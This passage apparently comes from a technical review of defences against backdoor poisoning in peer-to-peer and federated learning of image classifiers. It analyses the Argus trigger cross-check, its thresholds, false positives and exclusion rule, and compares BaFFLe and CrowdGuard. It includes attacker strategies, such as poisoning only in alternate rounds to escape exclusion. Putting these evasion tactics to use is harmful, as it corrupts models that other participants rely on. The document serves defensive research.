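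$$\frac{2(0.0625)+0.0009}{2(0.1875)+0.0009} \approx 0.33.$$

The brightness term is 1 because the means are equal.

| Second map compared with the first | Lit pixels in common | Covariance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4 | 0.1875 | 1.00 |
| Identical, at half strength | 4 | 0.0938 | 0.64 |
| Block shifted by one column | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.33 |
| Block shifted by one column and one row | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
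| No lit pixels in common | 0 | −0.0625 | −0.33 |

With equal strengths, the score is close to $(n-1)/3$, where $n$ is the number of shared pixels. It is zero at one shared pixel because four pixels placed at random among 16 overlap a given set of four in one pixel on average.

In practice, a one-column shift lowers the score less, because the window is larger than the patch. For a 3×3 patch well inside an 11×11 window, the score after the shift is about 0.64. Differences in strength also lower the score, although the comparison is meant to ignore them. A copy at half strength still scores well above the threshold that Argus uses on CIFAR-10.

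Finely textured triggers are harder to match. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) uses a checkerboard and its inverse to minimize the structure term. Moving a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its inverse, so two neighbours who recovered a checkerboard patch one pixel apart could get a score near −1 where the patches overlap. The eight test triggers are easier to match because they are solid squares, single pixels, a cross and a pair of lines.

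### Empty windows

The formula gives two blank windows a perfect score, which affects every comparison. If neither map has a lit pixel within a window, all the means, variances and covariances there are zero. Only the constants that prevent division by zero remain, so the formula reduces to $C_1C_2/(C_1C_2) = 1$.

Suppose one neighbour's map on CIFAR-10 is a solid 7×7 block in the top-left corner and another's is the same block in the bottom-right corner. Each block overlaps 144 of the 1,024 windows. In those 288 windows, one map is blank and the other is not, so the score is close to zero. In the other 736, both maps are blank and the score is 1. The average is about 0.72, well above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.42, although the blocks share no pixels.

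Recovered triggers are rarely this tidy, and a few stray pixels among the 51 are enough to fill many of the blank windows. Still, the measure depends on how compact the two patterns are as well as where they lie. This helps it separate planted patches, which are compact, from false triggers that scatter across the image, but becomes a weakness if the false triggers are compact too.

### Setting the threshold before training

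The threshold ξ has to sit above the similarity that two unrelated false triggers reach by accident. Biswas and colleagues estimate that level by simulation, before any training:

1. Draw an independent random number from a bell curve for every pixel of a blank image.
2. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter of width σ = 2 pixels, so that nearby pixels have similar values. This is a Gaussian random field, and it stands in for one false trigger.
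3. Make a second field in the same way, keep the strongest 5% of pixels in each and compute their similarity.
4. Repeat this for 10,000 pairs and take the 99th percentile as ξ.

The procedure uses no training data and no knowledge of the attacker's trigger, and takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Window | Average similarity of simulated pairs | Threshold ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
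| FEMNIST | 39 | 9×9 | 0.279 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51 | 11×11 | 0.195 | 0.42 |
| TinyImageNet | 205 | 19×19 | 0.058 | 0.15 |

Biswas and colleagues say the values are low on TinyImageNet because two random fields are less likely to line up on a larger image. Windows with no lit pixels probably account for much of the difference. On average, a window away from the edge contains about four lit pixels on FEMNIST, six on CIFAR-10 and 18 on TinyImageNet. Lit pixels form clumps of the same size on all three datasets, because σ is the same, so a small window misses every clump far more often than a large one.

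The width σ is the only quantity in the simulation that depends on the model. A false trigger comes from input gradients, which in a convolutional network vary on the scale of the first layer's filters. The CIFAR-10 model starts with 3×3 filters, whose half-width is 1.5, and Biswas and colleagues round this up to 2. A larger σ gives smoother fields and a higher threshold, so honest nodes lose fewer updates but attackers get more through. They prefer a σ that is too large to one that is too small because accepted honest updates dilute a backdoor that gets in once. They leave a more careful link between σ and the network's design to future work.

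With a 99th percentile threshold, two unrelated triggers have a 1% chance of matching in each comparison, so the risk of an accidental match grows with the number of neighbours. If every witness returns an unrelated trigger and one match is enough, a flagged sender with three neighbours has two witnesses and a 2% chance of being rejected. With 15 neighbours, it has 14 witnesses and a 13% chance. Requiring two confirmations (κ = 2) would reduce that to 0.8%. A dense network therefore needs a higher κ or a stricter percentile even when no node is lying.

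### Moving the threshold

Biswas and colleagues tested how much the exact value of ξ matters by varying it from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.5, two attackers and κ = 1.

At ξ = 1 only identical triggers match, so nodes reject nothing and the network is undefended. In the main comparison, which uses the same settings, the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 43.2% and an attack success rate of 72.4%, while Argus with ξ = 0.42 had 53.3% and 1.7%. On CIFAR-10, Argus rejected about 80% of malicious updates and 1.1% of honest ones, for a total of roughly 12% of all updates.

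Below ξ = 0.42, attack success falls further, but so does accuracy, because nodes reject more honest updates. Local-only detection rejects every flagged update, roughly three-quarters of all updates in this setting. Biswas and colleagues equate this with ξ = 0, but under the rule as written the two are close, not identical. A witness that found no trigger has nothing to compare, so it cannot confirm at any threshold, and two triggers with a negative score would not match even at zero.

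Small changes to the similarity threshold of 0.42 made little difference to accuracy or attack success. This may be because the scores for honest senders and attackers overlapped little. Biswas and colleagues plotted the scores for every pair of nodes that flagged the same sender on CIFAR-10, and pairs that flagged honest senders mostly scored below 0.42, while pairs that flagged attackers mostly scored above it. The low scores for attackers came mainly from early rounds, before the backdoor had taken hold, and from trigger searches that went wrong.

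### Testing the assumption of independence

The random-field model assumes that two neighbours' false triggers are independent. If they are, the false positive rate should be predictable from the number of updates that nodes flag and the 1% chance of an accidental match. Biswas and colleagues do not check this, and the arithmetic below is rough.

On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, nodes flag about 72% of honest updates in their own search. Each flagged sender has two witnesses. If a witness also flags the model 72% of the time, and its trigger then matches by chance 1% of the time, it confirms with a probability of 0.72%. The expected false positive rate is

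$$0.72 \times \big(1 - (1-0.0072)^2\big) \approx 1.0\%.$$

The measured rate is 1.1%. Witnesses probably flag the same skewed models as the asking node more than 72% of the time, but even if they always did, the predicted rate would rise only to 1.4%. The assumption holds up well here.

FEMNIST is different. Even if every node flagged every honest update, two witnesses with a 1% chance each could confirm at most 2% of them. The experiment with eight triggers, whose attack success rates appear in an earlier section, measured far more:

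| Trigger | Honest updates rejected, CIFAR-10 (α = 0.5) | Honest updates rejected, FEMNIST | Clean accuracy, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right, 1×1 | 0.7% | 34.6% | 72.8% |
| Bottom right, 3×3 | 2.4% | 26.8% | 73.0% |
| Bottom right, 5×5 | 1.2% | 31.9% | 72.5% |
| Top right, 3×3 | 1.0% | 31.7% | 72.9% |
| Top, left of centre, 1×1 | 0.7% | 29.0% | 72.9% |
| Centre, 3×3 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 72.9% |
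| Two separate lines, 3×3 | 0.7% | 29.1% | 72.9% |
| Centre cross, 5×5 | 0.9% | 39.5% | 72.8% |

The CIFAR-10 column averages 1.1% and the FEMNIST column 31.5%.

Part of the gap arises because a node that permanently excludes a neighbour rejects everything that neighbour sends afterwards, and the rate counts each of those rejections. Under the Argus settings, a node excludes a neighbour after two confirmed detections in a row and one more within the next three rounds. If honest senders suffered new false confirmations independently at 12% to 16% a round, exclusions over the 80 rounds of FEMNIST training would raise the measured rate to about 27% to 40%. At 2% a round, exclusions would add almost nothing. So the true rate of new false confirmations may be well below the figures in the table, but it is still at least six times what the model allows.

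### Why false triggers agree on FEMNIST

Biswas and colleagues say the higher false positive rate is consistent with their simulation, in which unrelated triggers were more alike on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10. This doesn't fully explain the rate, because they had already raised the threshold ξ to 0.51 on FEMNIST so that 99% of simulated pairs would fall below it. Something must make real false triggers more alike than simulated ones.

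The shift need not be large. If similarities on FEMNIST spread as widely as in the simulation, an average of about 0.38 instead of 0.28 would put about 7% of pairs above the threshold, roughly the share that the calculation with exclusions requires.

The simulated fields may be too rough. The FEMNIST model starts with 5×5 filters, so the half-width rule gives σ = 2.5, or 3 after rounding up. But the calibration uses σ = 2 for all three datasets. A wider blur would have given a higher threshold, though nobody has reported how much higher or how many false positives it would have prevented.

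The simulation also treats every position in the image alike, but handwritten characters sit near the centre with blank margins around them, so a pattern that turns one character into another is likely to lie near the centre too. Suppose two neighbours' false triggers have nothing in common except that both lie within the central 10×10 pixels. Of the 784 windows, 460 are blank in both maps and score 1, so the overall score is 0.59 even if the others average zero, which is enough for a match at ξ = 0.51.

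Neighbours' triggers may also match because both nodes found the same natural trigger, a real feature of the kind that models trained on clean data contain. Among FEMNIST's 62 digits and letters, one short stroke separates an F from an E, and a small tail separates an O from a Q. Two nodes searching the same clean model for a small change that forces the prediction "E" could both arrive at the bottom stroke. This is more likely on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10 because FEMNIST nodes differ more in handwriting than in the mix of characters they hold. Neighbours therefore search with similar images, and the cross-check depends on their images being different.

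The remaining possibility is that some of the rejected honest nodes carry the backdoor, like the infected node in the previous section. Rejecting such a node counts as a false positive because the node is not an attacker. FEMNIST models pick up the backdoor easily, and without a defence the attack success rate was 99.8%. But with Argus the rate ended at 0.5% or less for seven of the eight triggers, so hardly any honest node still had a working backdoor at the end of training. Infection could explain the false positives only if it happened early, led to permanent exclusions and then faded.

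The false positive rate does not follow the attack success rate across the eight triggers. The 5×5 square has the highest remaining attack success rate, 3.7%, but an unremarkable false positive rate of 31.9%. The cross has the highest false positive rate, 39.5%, and an attack success rate of 0.1%. Biswas and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs, so differences of a few points between triggers may be chance.

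A FEMNIST run with no attackers would separate infection from the other causes, since any remaining false positives could come only from honest models. A plot of the similarity scores on FEMNIST would show whether false triggers are more alike in general or whether a few honest senders account for most of the matches. Biswas and colleagues give such plots only for CIFAR-10.

### Why accuracy hardly suffered

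On FEMNIST, Argus reached a clean accuracy of 72.8% in the main comparison, 0.7 points below the oracle, which rejects no honest updates. Across the eight triggers, clean accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 73.0%, and a higher false positive rate did not appear to lower it.

Multi-Krum is a useful comparison because its rejection rate is fixed. In these tests it drops one of each node's three neighbours in every round, so the 14 honest nodes reject 14 of 42 updates. At most 6 of the 42 come from attackers, so Multi-Krum rejects at least 8 of the 36 honest updates, or 22%. Its accuracy on FEMNIST was 73.2%, within 0.3 points of the oracle. On TinyImageNet, where it rejected the same share, its accuracy was 10.9 points below the oracle.

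FEMNIST tolerates lost updates unusually well because the task is fairly easy and neighbours hold much the same characters. Accuracy close to the oracle's is therefore weak evidence that a defence rarely rejects honest nodes, unless rejecting them would noticeably lower accuracy on that dataset.

### Comparing labels as well as patterns

The published confirmation rule compares only the patterns, not the labels they force. If A finds a patch that gets images classified as "horse" and B finds a similar patch that gets them classified as "deer", B's answer still counts as confirmation.

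Requiring both triggers to have the same target label would add almost no communication, since a label is a single number. It should rarely cause a planted backdoor to be missed, because every neighbour searches the same model, which has one target label. Occasional misses are possible on FEMNIST, where a node testing on one image per class could mistake a target of zero for the letter O.

Requiring the labels to match too would remove many or few false positives, depending on why the false triggers agree. If neighbours match because their patterns both lie near the centre, or because both maps are mostly blank, their labels will often differ and the condition would reject many of these matches. If they match because both found the stroke that turns an F into an E, their labels also agree and the condition would change little. The same applies to a skewed model that leans towards "horse"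 whatever the image. Recording how often the labels agree would help distinguish these explanations, even if nodes did not act on it.

### What a match can establish

The two examiners of a model have little in common apart from the model, so when their triggers match more than chance and similar images would explain, the likely cause is a pattern in the model. The match doesn't show how the pattern got there. An attacker may have planted it, an honest node may have picked it up from an attacker, or it may be an ordinary feature of the classes. An honest photographer whose horse pictures all carry a small logo would fail the test just as an attacker would, because every neighbour would find the logo.

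Raising κ adds witnesses, which makes an accidental match less likely, but ten neighbours who all find the logo still don't know whether someone put it there on purpose. Finding that out takes a different kind of evidence, some of which comes from Ex-Ray, the test that Liu and colleagues propose. Ex-Ray clears a model only if every trigger recovered from it turns out to be natural. In a neighbourhood, any witness with clean images of both classes could run the test on a confirmed trigger, even if the asking node could not. But the logo would still look planted, because it is not one of the features that distinguish horses from trucks.

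The origin of the pattern may not matter much for a single update. A model that classifies anything with a certain logo as a horse is unsafe to average in, whoever trained it, and rejecting it loses one neighbour's contribution for one round. The origin matters much more when a node uses a series of matches to decide that the sender is malicious and then permanently ignores its updates.

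## Excluding a neighbour after repeated detections

In Argus, a node that repeatedly confirms triggers in one neighbour's models permanently stops accepting that neighbour's updates. Biswas and colleagues include this step because it saves the work of searching models from a known attacker and limits the harm from malicious updates that the search misses.

### Rejecting most malicious updates is not enough

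Biswas and colleagues measured that harm on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and a single attacker in the usual network of 16 nodes. The honest nodes rejected a fixed share of the attacker's updates at regular intervals, without running a detector.

| Malicious updates rejected | Average attack success rate at honest nodes |
|---|---|
| None | About 60% |
| 50% | About 55% |
| 75% | About 34% |

With no rejections, the attacker's direct neighbours picked up the backdoor first, with attack success passing 80%, and the other nodes followed later. Rejecting half of the malicious updates made little difference, and rejecting three-quarters still left attack success above half its original level.

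A simple model shows why rejecting half of the malicious updates doesn't halve the backdoor's strength. Suppose that in each round, the accepted malicious updates close 1.5% of the gap between the backdoor's current strength and full strength, while honest training removes 1% of the current strength. The backdoor then settles at 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60% of full strength. Rejecting half of the malicious updates halves the 1.5% rate, which lowers this level only to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Rejecting three-quarters lowers it to 27%. The rates are invented to match the undefended level, and the values measured with rejection are even higher than the model's.

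The backdoor is hard to remove because honest training erases it slowly. In another run, the attacker poisoned its updates for 100 rounds, then stopped. Over the next 80 rounds, the attack success rate fell by only about 30 percentage points, and it rebounded quickly when the attacker resumed at round 180. The simple model gives a similar drop, from 60% to 27%.

### Where the attacker sits in the network

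In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros and colleagues tested how much attackers gain by choosing their positions. They placed three attackers among 60 nodes learning to recognise handwritten digits. The attackers multiplied their updates by ten to outweigh the honest ones. The tests compared attackers at random nodes with attackers at well-connected nodes, chosen for example by number of neighbours or by PageRank, which ranks nodes by the links pointing to them.

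When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy, attackers at well-connected nodes generally succeeded about twice as often as attackers at random ones. By 97% accuracy, the attack was highly successful from any position. A good position made the backdoor spread faster but hardly changed the final result, so a defence has less time to exclude an attacker at a well-connected node. Attackers who could see only a fifth of the network's nodes still reached 98% success after training converged, compared with 99% for those who could see all of them.

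The network with hubs was the most vulnerable, but it also had 576 links, compared with 166 and 360 in the other two types, so its density may explain part of the difference.

Syros and colleagues also cut connections at random so that each node missed updates from two, four or six neighbours. This generally helped the attackers when accuracy was at 80% or 90%, but no longer did at 95%. False rejections remove honest updates too. If one of a node's three neighbours is an attacker, rejecting one honest neighbour raises the weight of the attacker's model from a quarter to a third, and rejecting both raises it to a half.

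### Three states of trust

Each node keeps a separate record of each neighbour, which is in one of three states:

- **Trusted.** This is the starting state. The node searches the neighbour's model and rejects the update only if witnesses confirm a trigger.
- **Suspected.** A neighbour enters this state after $k_1$ confirmed detections in a row. The node keeps searching its models but rejects all its updates, whatever the search finds.
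- **Ejected.** If the node confirms at least $k_2$ more detections in the next $k_3$ rounds, it excludes the neighbour permanently. Otherwise the neighbour becomes trusted again.

Biswas and colleagues used $k_1 = 2$, $k_2 = 1$ and $k_3 = 3$, so a node excludes a neighbour after two detections in a row and one more within three rounds. The table applies this rule to three neighbours over six rounds.

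| Neighbour | Rounds with a confirmed detection | Rounds in which the node uses the update | State after round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1, 2 | 6 | Trusted |
| M | 1, 2, 4 | None | Ejected |
| P | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | Trusted |

After two false detections in a row, the node ignores five of H's updates, the two it flagged and those from the three rounds of suspicion. P has as many detections as M but never two in a row, so the node never suspects P.

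An attacker who knows the rule could imitate P by sending a backdoored model only in alternate rounds. The node would never exclude it, and every backdoored update that the search missed would enter the node's model. The rebound at round 180 suggests that a backdoor can survive such pauses. Biswas and colleagues did not test Argus against such an attacker.

### The chance of exclusion in 50 rounds

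Suppose a node confirms a detection for a given neighbour with probability $p$ in each round, independently of other rounds. The chance that two detections in a row and at least one more in the following three rounds begin at a particular round is

$$\pi(p) = p^2\big(1-(1-p)^3\big).$$

For an honest neighbour, Biswas and colleagues set $p$ to their CIFAR-10 false positive rate of 1.1%. Then $p^2$ is 0.000121, the second factor is 0.0326, and π is about 0.000004. A sequence that leads to exclusion takes at least three rounds, so within 50 rounds it can begin in any of the first 48. Adding π over those 48 rounds gives a chance of exclusion of at most 0.019%.

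For an attacker they need a lower limit on the chance of exclusion, and they assume that the node detects 80% of malicious updates and misses 20%. They divide the 50 rounds into eight blocks of six, with two rounds left over. A block counts only if it starts with a miss, followed by two detections and at least one more in the last three rounds. The initial miss ensures that detections from the previous block don't affect the result. The chance of this pattern is 0.2 × 0.635, or 12.7%, so the chance that an attacker survives all eight blocks is at most

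$$(1-0.127)^8 \approx 33.7\%.$$

This bound is loose because it doesn't count blocks that start with three detections in a row, which is the most likely way to exclude an attacker. The node detects three malicious updates in a row 51% of the time. A later bound in the same paper tracks the neighbour from state to state and assumes the least favourable state at the start of each block. It puts the attacker's chance of surviving 50 rounds below 0.01%.

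The two figures for attackers and the one for honest neighbours each apply to one node's record of one neighbour. The CIFAR-10 runs last 160 rounds, which raises the upper bound on the chance of wrongly excluding an honest neighbour to 0.06%. If the attackers are not linked to each other, the 14 honest nodes hold 36 records of honest neighbours in total, so the chance of at least one wrongful exclusion across the network is at most about 2%.

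### Detection before exclusion

The assumed 80% detection rate is an average over whole training runs, so, like the false positive rate, it includes the automatic rejections that follow an exclusion, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. The detection rate before exclusion must be lower, and a rough count suggests it is much lower.

Clustering of detections was measured on 643 pairs of consecutive rounds from before attackers were excluded. Three runs, each with six links from an attacker to an honest node, give about 37 such rounds per link. If nodes in those runs accepted 20% of malicious updates, they accepted 32 of the 160 on each link, all before exclusion. They would then have rejected only about five of the 37 updates sent on each link before exclusion, or one in eight.

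With a constant detection rate of one in eight, an attacker would have about an 80% chance of surviving 50 rounds. Nodes excluded attackers much sooner, so detections must have come in clusters. They were probably rare while the backdoor was weak and then happened in nearly every round. This would also explain why Argus reduced attack success to 1.7%, while rejecting 75% of updates at regular intervals left it at 34%. Argus accepts malicious updates mainly at the start, when they carry little of the backdoor, and none after exclusion. The bound below 0.01% gives little information about this early period, when a backdoor gets in.

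### When false detections repeat

The bound for an honest neighbour depends heavily on independence between rounds. A neighbour's data stay the same and its model changes gradually, so the cause of a false detection in one round may still be present in the next.

Biswas and colleagues extended the bound to allow for this. They measured the correlation between detections in consecutive rounds, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always agree. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.09 for honest neighbours and 0.31 for attackers. The table gives the extended bound over 50 rounds. The last column shows the result of the same formula for a stricter rule, which requires three detections in a row before a neighbour is suspected.

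| Correlation | Chance of a false detection right after another | Honest neighbour excluded, at most | With three in a row, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.019% | 0.0002% |
| 0.09 (measured) | 10% | 0.62% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 19.4% | 11.5% |

Even the small measured correlation raises the bound more than thirtyfold, because a false detection is nine times as likely just after another one. The stricter rule lowers the bound a lot when errors are nearly independent, but by less than half at a correlation of 0.6, because a neighbour with two false detections in a row will probably have a third.

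A single correlation also can't show whether errors cluster slightly for every neighbour or heavily for a few. Suppose 35 of the 36 records have a false positive rate of 0.6% and one has a rate of 20%, with errors independent from round to round within each record. The average rate is then 1.1% and the correlation across all records is 0.09, which match the measured values. But the neighbour with the 20% rate has a 53% chance of exclusion within 50 rounds and a 92% chance within 160.

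The CIFAR-10 runs probably didn't contain such an extreme case. Biswas and colleagues counted 17,112 pairs of consecutive rounds for honest neighbours before any exclusion. Three full runs with 36 records each would give 17,172 pairs, so nodes excluded very few honest neighbours or excluded them only near the end.

FEMNIST is likely to be worse. By the earlier estimate, nodes there falsely confirm a trigger in 12% to 16% of honest updates each round. If rounds are independent, the rule would exclude between a quarter and a half of honest neighbours over the 80 rounds of training.

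Several nodes can also make the same error. With κ = 1, if A and D find matching triggers in H's model, each confirms the other's suspicion and both reject the update in the same round. A run of false matches can therefore lead both to exclude H at the same time. The extended bound treats each record separately, so it remains valid for one neighbour but doesn't limit how often several exclude H at once.

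### A few participants can receive most of the false alarms

FedMAST, a defence for federated learning, shows how unevenly false alarms can be distributed. The server scores each update on several measures, including how the sender's updates change over time, and rejects the suspicious ones. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants over 200 rounds. The server picked ten participants in each round.

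Across experiments with six attacks, five participants sent 6.5% of the honest updates but received 33.2% of the false rejections. The server rejected 69.2% of their updates, compared with 13.5% of all honest updates. In a run with α = 0.3, five participants sent 8.3% of the honest updates and received 28.3% of the false rejections. The server rejected 83.0% of their updates and 19.0% of everyone else's.

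In the α = 0.3 run, these participants did not hold unusual mixes of classes. Their most common class made up 43.3% of their data on average, compared with 45.9% across all participants, and their classes were about as evenly spread. Subramanian and colleagues say only that the natural variation of some participants resembles an attack. The defence may also contribute to the repeated detections, because part of its score accumulates over a participant's successive updates.

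The damage barely showed in the shared model, whose accuracy in that run was 95.74% before the attack began and 95.26% in the final round. A defence can therefore ignore most of what a few honest participants send without an obvious drop in overall accuracy.

FedMAST doesn't exclude anyone permanently, so the five participants in the first set of experiments still had about three in ten of their updates accepted. The Argus rule would be much harsher at the same error rates. Participants in these runs sent an average of about 20 updates each. If errors were independent, a participant with a 69.2% rejection rate would almost certainly be excluded within 20 updates, while one with the average rate of 13.5% would have a 9% chance of exclusion. Biswas and colleagues don't report how false positives are distributed among honest nodes, so it is unclear whether Argus concentrates them in the same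 way.

### What permanent exclusion costs

Suppose H has three neighbours and holds most of the horse pictures in its part of the network. If one neighbour excludes H, the horse pictures still influence that neighbour through the other two, but later and more weakly. If all three exclude H, nothing it learns reaches the rest of the network. H can still receive its neighbours' models and average them into its own, so it may not notice a problem.

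A node also can't correct a mistaken exclusion, because it stops searching the excluded neighbour's models and never finds out that the false trigger has disappeared. Skewed data shift a model most in early training, when the model is still inaccurate, so a few unlucky rounds then could remove H's influence for the rest of the run. Each neighbour that has excluded H also keeps the trigger it stored for H and returns it when others ask about H. If H's false triggers look similar over time, each exclusion makes another more likely.

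Biswas and colleagues intend neighbours to exclude honest nodes infected with the backdoor too. Since backdoors last for many rounds, an infected node would otherwise go on spreading the attacker's trigger long after its neighbours had excluded the attacker. But its neighbours would never accept it again, even though it may lose the backdoor as it trains on clean data and averages in clean models. An attacker could also isolate an honest node by infecting it so that the others exclude it.

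Excluding the neighbour temporarily and searching again after, say, 30 rounds would avoid some of this. An attacker could wait for the exclusion to end, so the node would have to treat a returning neighbour more strictly than a new one. Alternatively, Biswas and colleagues suggest that once witnesses confirm a trigger, a node could use it to remove the backdoor from the update and keep the rest. Other researchers have shown that this is feasible with one central model and in federated learning, but nobody has yet tried it in Argus.

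Syros and colleagues avoid exclusion by limiting how much any neighbour can change a node's model. Each node shrinks a neighbour's update if its length exceeds 0.1, and shrinks its own update if the length exceeds 1. In their main test, with 10% attackers, this cut attack success to zero and left accuracy at 96%. It did much worse in the Argus tests on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, with 24.9% attack success and 38.4% clean accuracy, compared with 1.7% and 53.3% for Argus. The method is also vulnerable to early infection. On harder datasets the nodes don't limit updates for the first 50 rounds or so, because their models need time to align. When Biswas and colleagues allowed such a period on FEMNIST, the backdoor entered during it and stayed.

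### What the convergence theorem covers

Biswas and colleagues prove that once nodes have excluded every attacker, Argus trains at a rate comparable to ordinary decentralised learning. The average squared gradient at the nodes' models shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so on average the models approach a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss. False positives slow this down but don't prevent it. After $T$ rounds with $n$ nodes, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

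$$\frac{L\Delta_0}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta\, C_\rho V\, L\Delta_0}{nT}} + \left(\frac{C_\rho V\,(L\Delta_0)^2}{T^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is how far the starting loss is above its minimum, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The term $V$ is the sum of $\sigma^2$, the noise from training on random batches, and $\varsigma^2$, which measures how much the nodes' data differ.

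False positives enter through $C_\rho$ and $\beta$. The number $\rho$ is the largest share of the squared disagreement between nodes that can remain, on average, after one round of averaging, and

$$C_\rho = \frac{\rho\,(1+3\rho)}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

When nodes reject more honest updates, their models stay further apart, and both $\rho$ and $C_\rho$ rise. The other quantity, $\beta$, measures how unequal the nodes' influence becomes. If no node rejects an update, each node's model has a total weight of 1 across the network, a quarter in its own average and a quarter in each neighbour's. If A rejects H, H's total drops to 3/4 and the models that A still accepts gain weight. $\beta$ is the average squared difference between these totals and 1.

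The published formula omits a term. With no false positives $\beta$ is zero and the middle part disappears, although noise from random batches should still leave an error of that order. The proof keeps this noise until its last step. With it, the middle part becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta_0\,\big[\sigma^2+(1+C_\rho)\,\beta V\big]}{nT}}.$$

The next table shows this for a network with three neighbours per node, where $\rho$ is 0.68 without rejections. The last column uses the constants from the proof and assumes identical data.

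| False positive rate | $\rho$ | $C_\rho$ | $\beta$ | Size of the middle part, relative to no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1% | 0.68 | 21 | 0.003 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 44 | 0.09 | 18 |

These are worst-case limits with loose constants, and measured accuracy fell much less. On FEMNIST, with false positive rates around 30%, Argus stayed within one percentage point of the oracle's accuracy. The formula is more useful for showing that false positives and heterogeneity amplify each other's effect, because $\beta$ multiplies $\varsigma^2$. Rejecting an honest update therefore does more harm when the sender's data differ from everyone else's.

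The theorem's assumptions limit how much it covers:

- **A regular network.** Every node must have the same number of neighbours. In the standard test, excluding two attackers with no neighbours in common leaves six of the 14 honest nodes with two neighbours and eight with three, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this restriction.
- **No attackers left.** A further result covers the whole run, provided that the attackers haven't pushed the honest models arbitrarily far off before exclusion. For 90% confidence, six links to attackers and an 80% detection rate, its formula allows 216 rounds for exclusion alone, longer than the 160-round runs. The tighter exclusion bound would shorten this.
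- **Honest neighbours always trusted.** The proof allows for single rejections but not for suspicion or exclusion. With 36 records and independent errors at 1.1%, the chance that some honest neighbour becomes suspected is at most 22% in 50 rounds and 70% in 160, so the guarantee is weak for a full run.
- **Random rejections.** The proof treats false positives as equally likely for every honest neighbour and independent of that round's training. If a few participants receive most of them, the network learns mainly from everyone else's data, and the formula doesn't capture that loss.

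The proof also assumes one training step between exchanges, while the experiments use 5 to 60. The theorem covers only the loss on ordinary data, so a network could converge as it describes and still contain a backdoor introduced before the nodes excluded the attackers.

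## Cross-checks that go through a central server

In federated learning, the server can ask any participant to examine a model, whereas a node in Argus can ask only the sender's other neighbours. Defences that use the server in this way differ in which model they ask participants to examine and in what the participants send back, from a single vote to a table of scores.

### BaFFLe: voting on a whole round

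Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, ask participants to judge the new shared model after the server has averaged the updates. The server never inspects an individual update, so participants can use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined result. A round works like this:

1. The server picks ten participants at random, and they train as usual. It averages their updates into a new shared model.
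2. The server picks ten validators at random and sends each one the new model and the last 21 models it accepted.
3. Each validator runs all these models on its own images. For every class it records two error rates. For "horse", these are the share of its images that are horses the model gets wrong, and the share that are other things the model calls horses.
4. It works out how much each rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, each step gives 20 numbers, which it treats as a point in space.
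5. It measures how isolated the newest point is from the earlier ones. If the point is more isolated than recent ones were on average, the validator votes to reject.
6. If the number of rejecting votes reaches a quorum, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

Validators don't need images with the trigger because the method relies on a side effect of the attack. Training a model to call cars in front of a striped background "bird" is likely to change its errors on ordinary cars or birds too. An attacker can check for these changes on its own images but not on the validators'.

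A validator with no horse images records a horse error rate of zero for every model, so that rate is uninformative. The validator can still detect when a new model starts misclassifying trucks as horses. Such validators vote in BaFFLe, and the quorum allows for honest validators who judge wrongly because their data are uneven.

Suppose two of the ten validators are malicious and two of the eight honest ones always judge wrongly. A poisoned model then gets six votes for rejection and a clean one gets four, so a quorum of five or six rejects only the poisoned model. If four honest validators judge wrongly, a poisoned model gets four votes and a clean one gets six, so no quorum can reject the poisoned model without also rejecting the clean one. Andreina and colleagues calculate that ten validators can tolerate up to 3.33 malicious ones even if half the honest ones are wrong. That holds only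 if the honest validators who miss poisoned models don't also reject clean ones.

The tests used a single level of heterogeneity, α = 0.9, with 100 participants on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST. With 20 steps of history, a quorum of five and a model that had already stabilised, the validators missed no poisoned rounds. They rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server ran the same check alone on its own small dataset, it rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10, so using the participants' data helped.

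The perfect detection is less certain, because each configuration had at most 15 poisoned rounds, and a method that misses one in ten would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time. Detection also depended heavily on the length of the history. With 10 steps, validators missed every poisoned round on FEMNIST, and with 30 they missed 20% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

BaFFLe does not identify individual participants as attackers, so it could never exclude the horse-heavy node from earlier sections. A false alarm discards one round of work by ten participants. But an attacker who takes part often can stop the training. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) object in *FLShield* that the server has to reject every round if every average contains a poisoned update. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, only about a third of random groups of ten contain no attacker.

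Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, later tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against an attacker that trains its model to stay close to honest ones, and the backdoor reached an 80% success rate. They explain that BaFFLe checks only a model's final answers, which any careful attacker will keep normal. Their test began at round 100, before the model had settled, with 30 clean rounds of warm-up, whereas BaFFLe's own tests switched the defence on at round 530 at the earliest. They also designed a competing method, but their test shows that the original results don't extend to every attacker and every stage of training.

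### CrowdGuard: examining the inner layers

In CrowdGuard, participants examine each other's individual models, including the outputs of the inner layers. Sharing a participant's model could expose that participant's data, so CrowdGuard sends the models encrypted between enclaves, which are sealed parts of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

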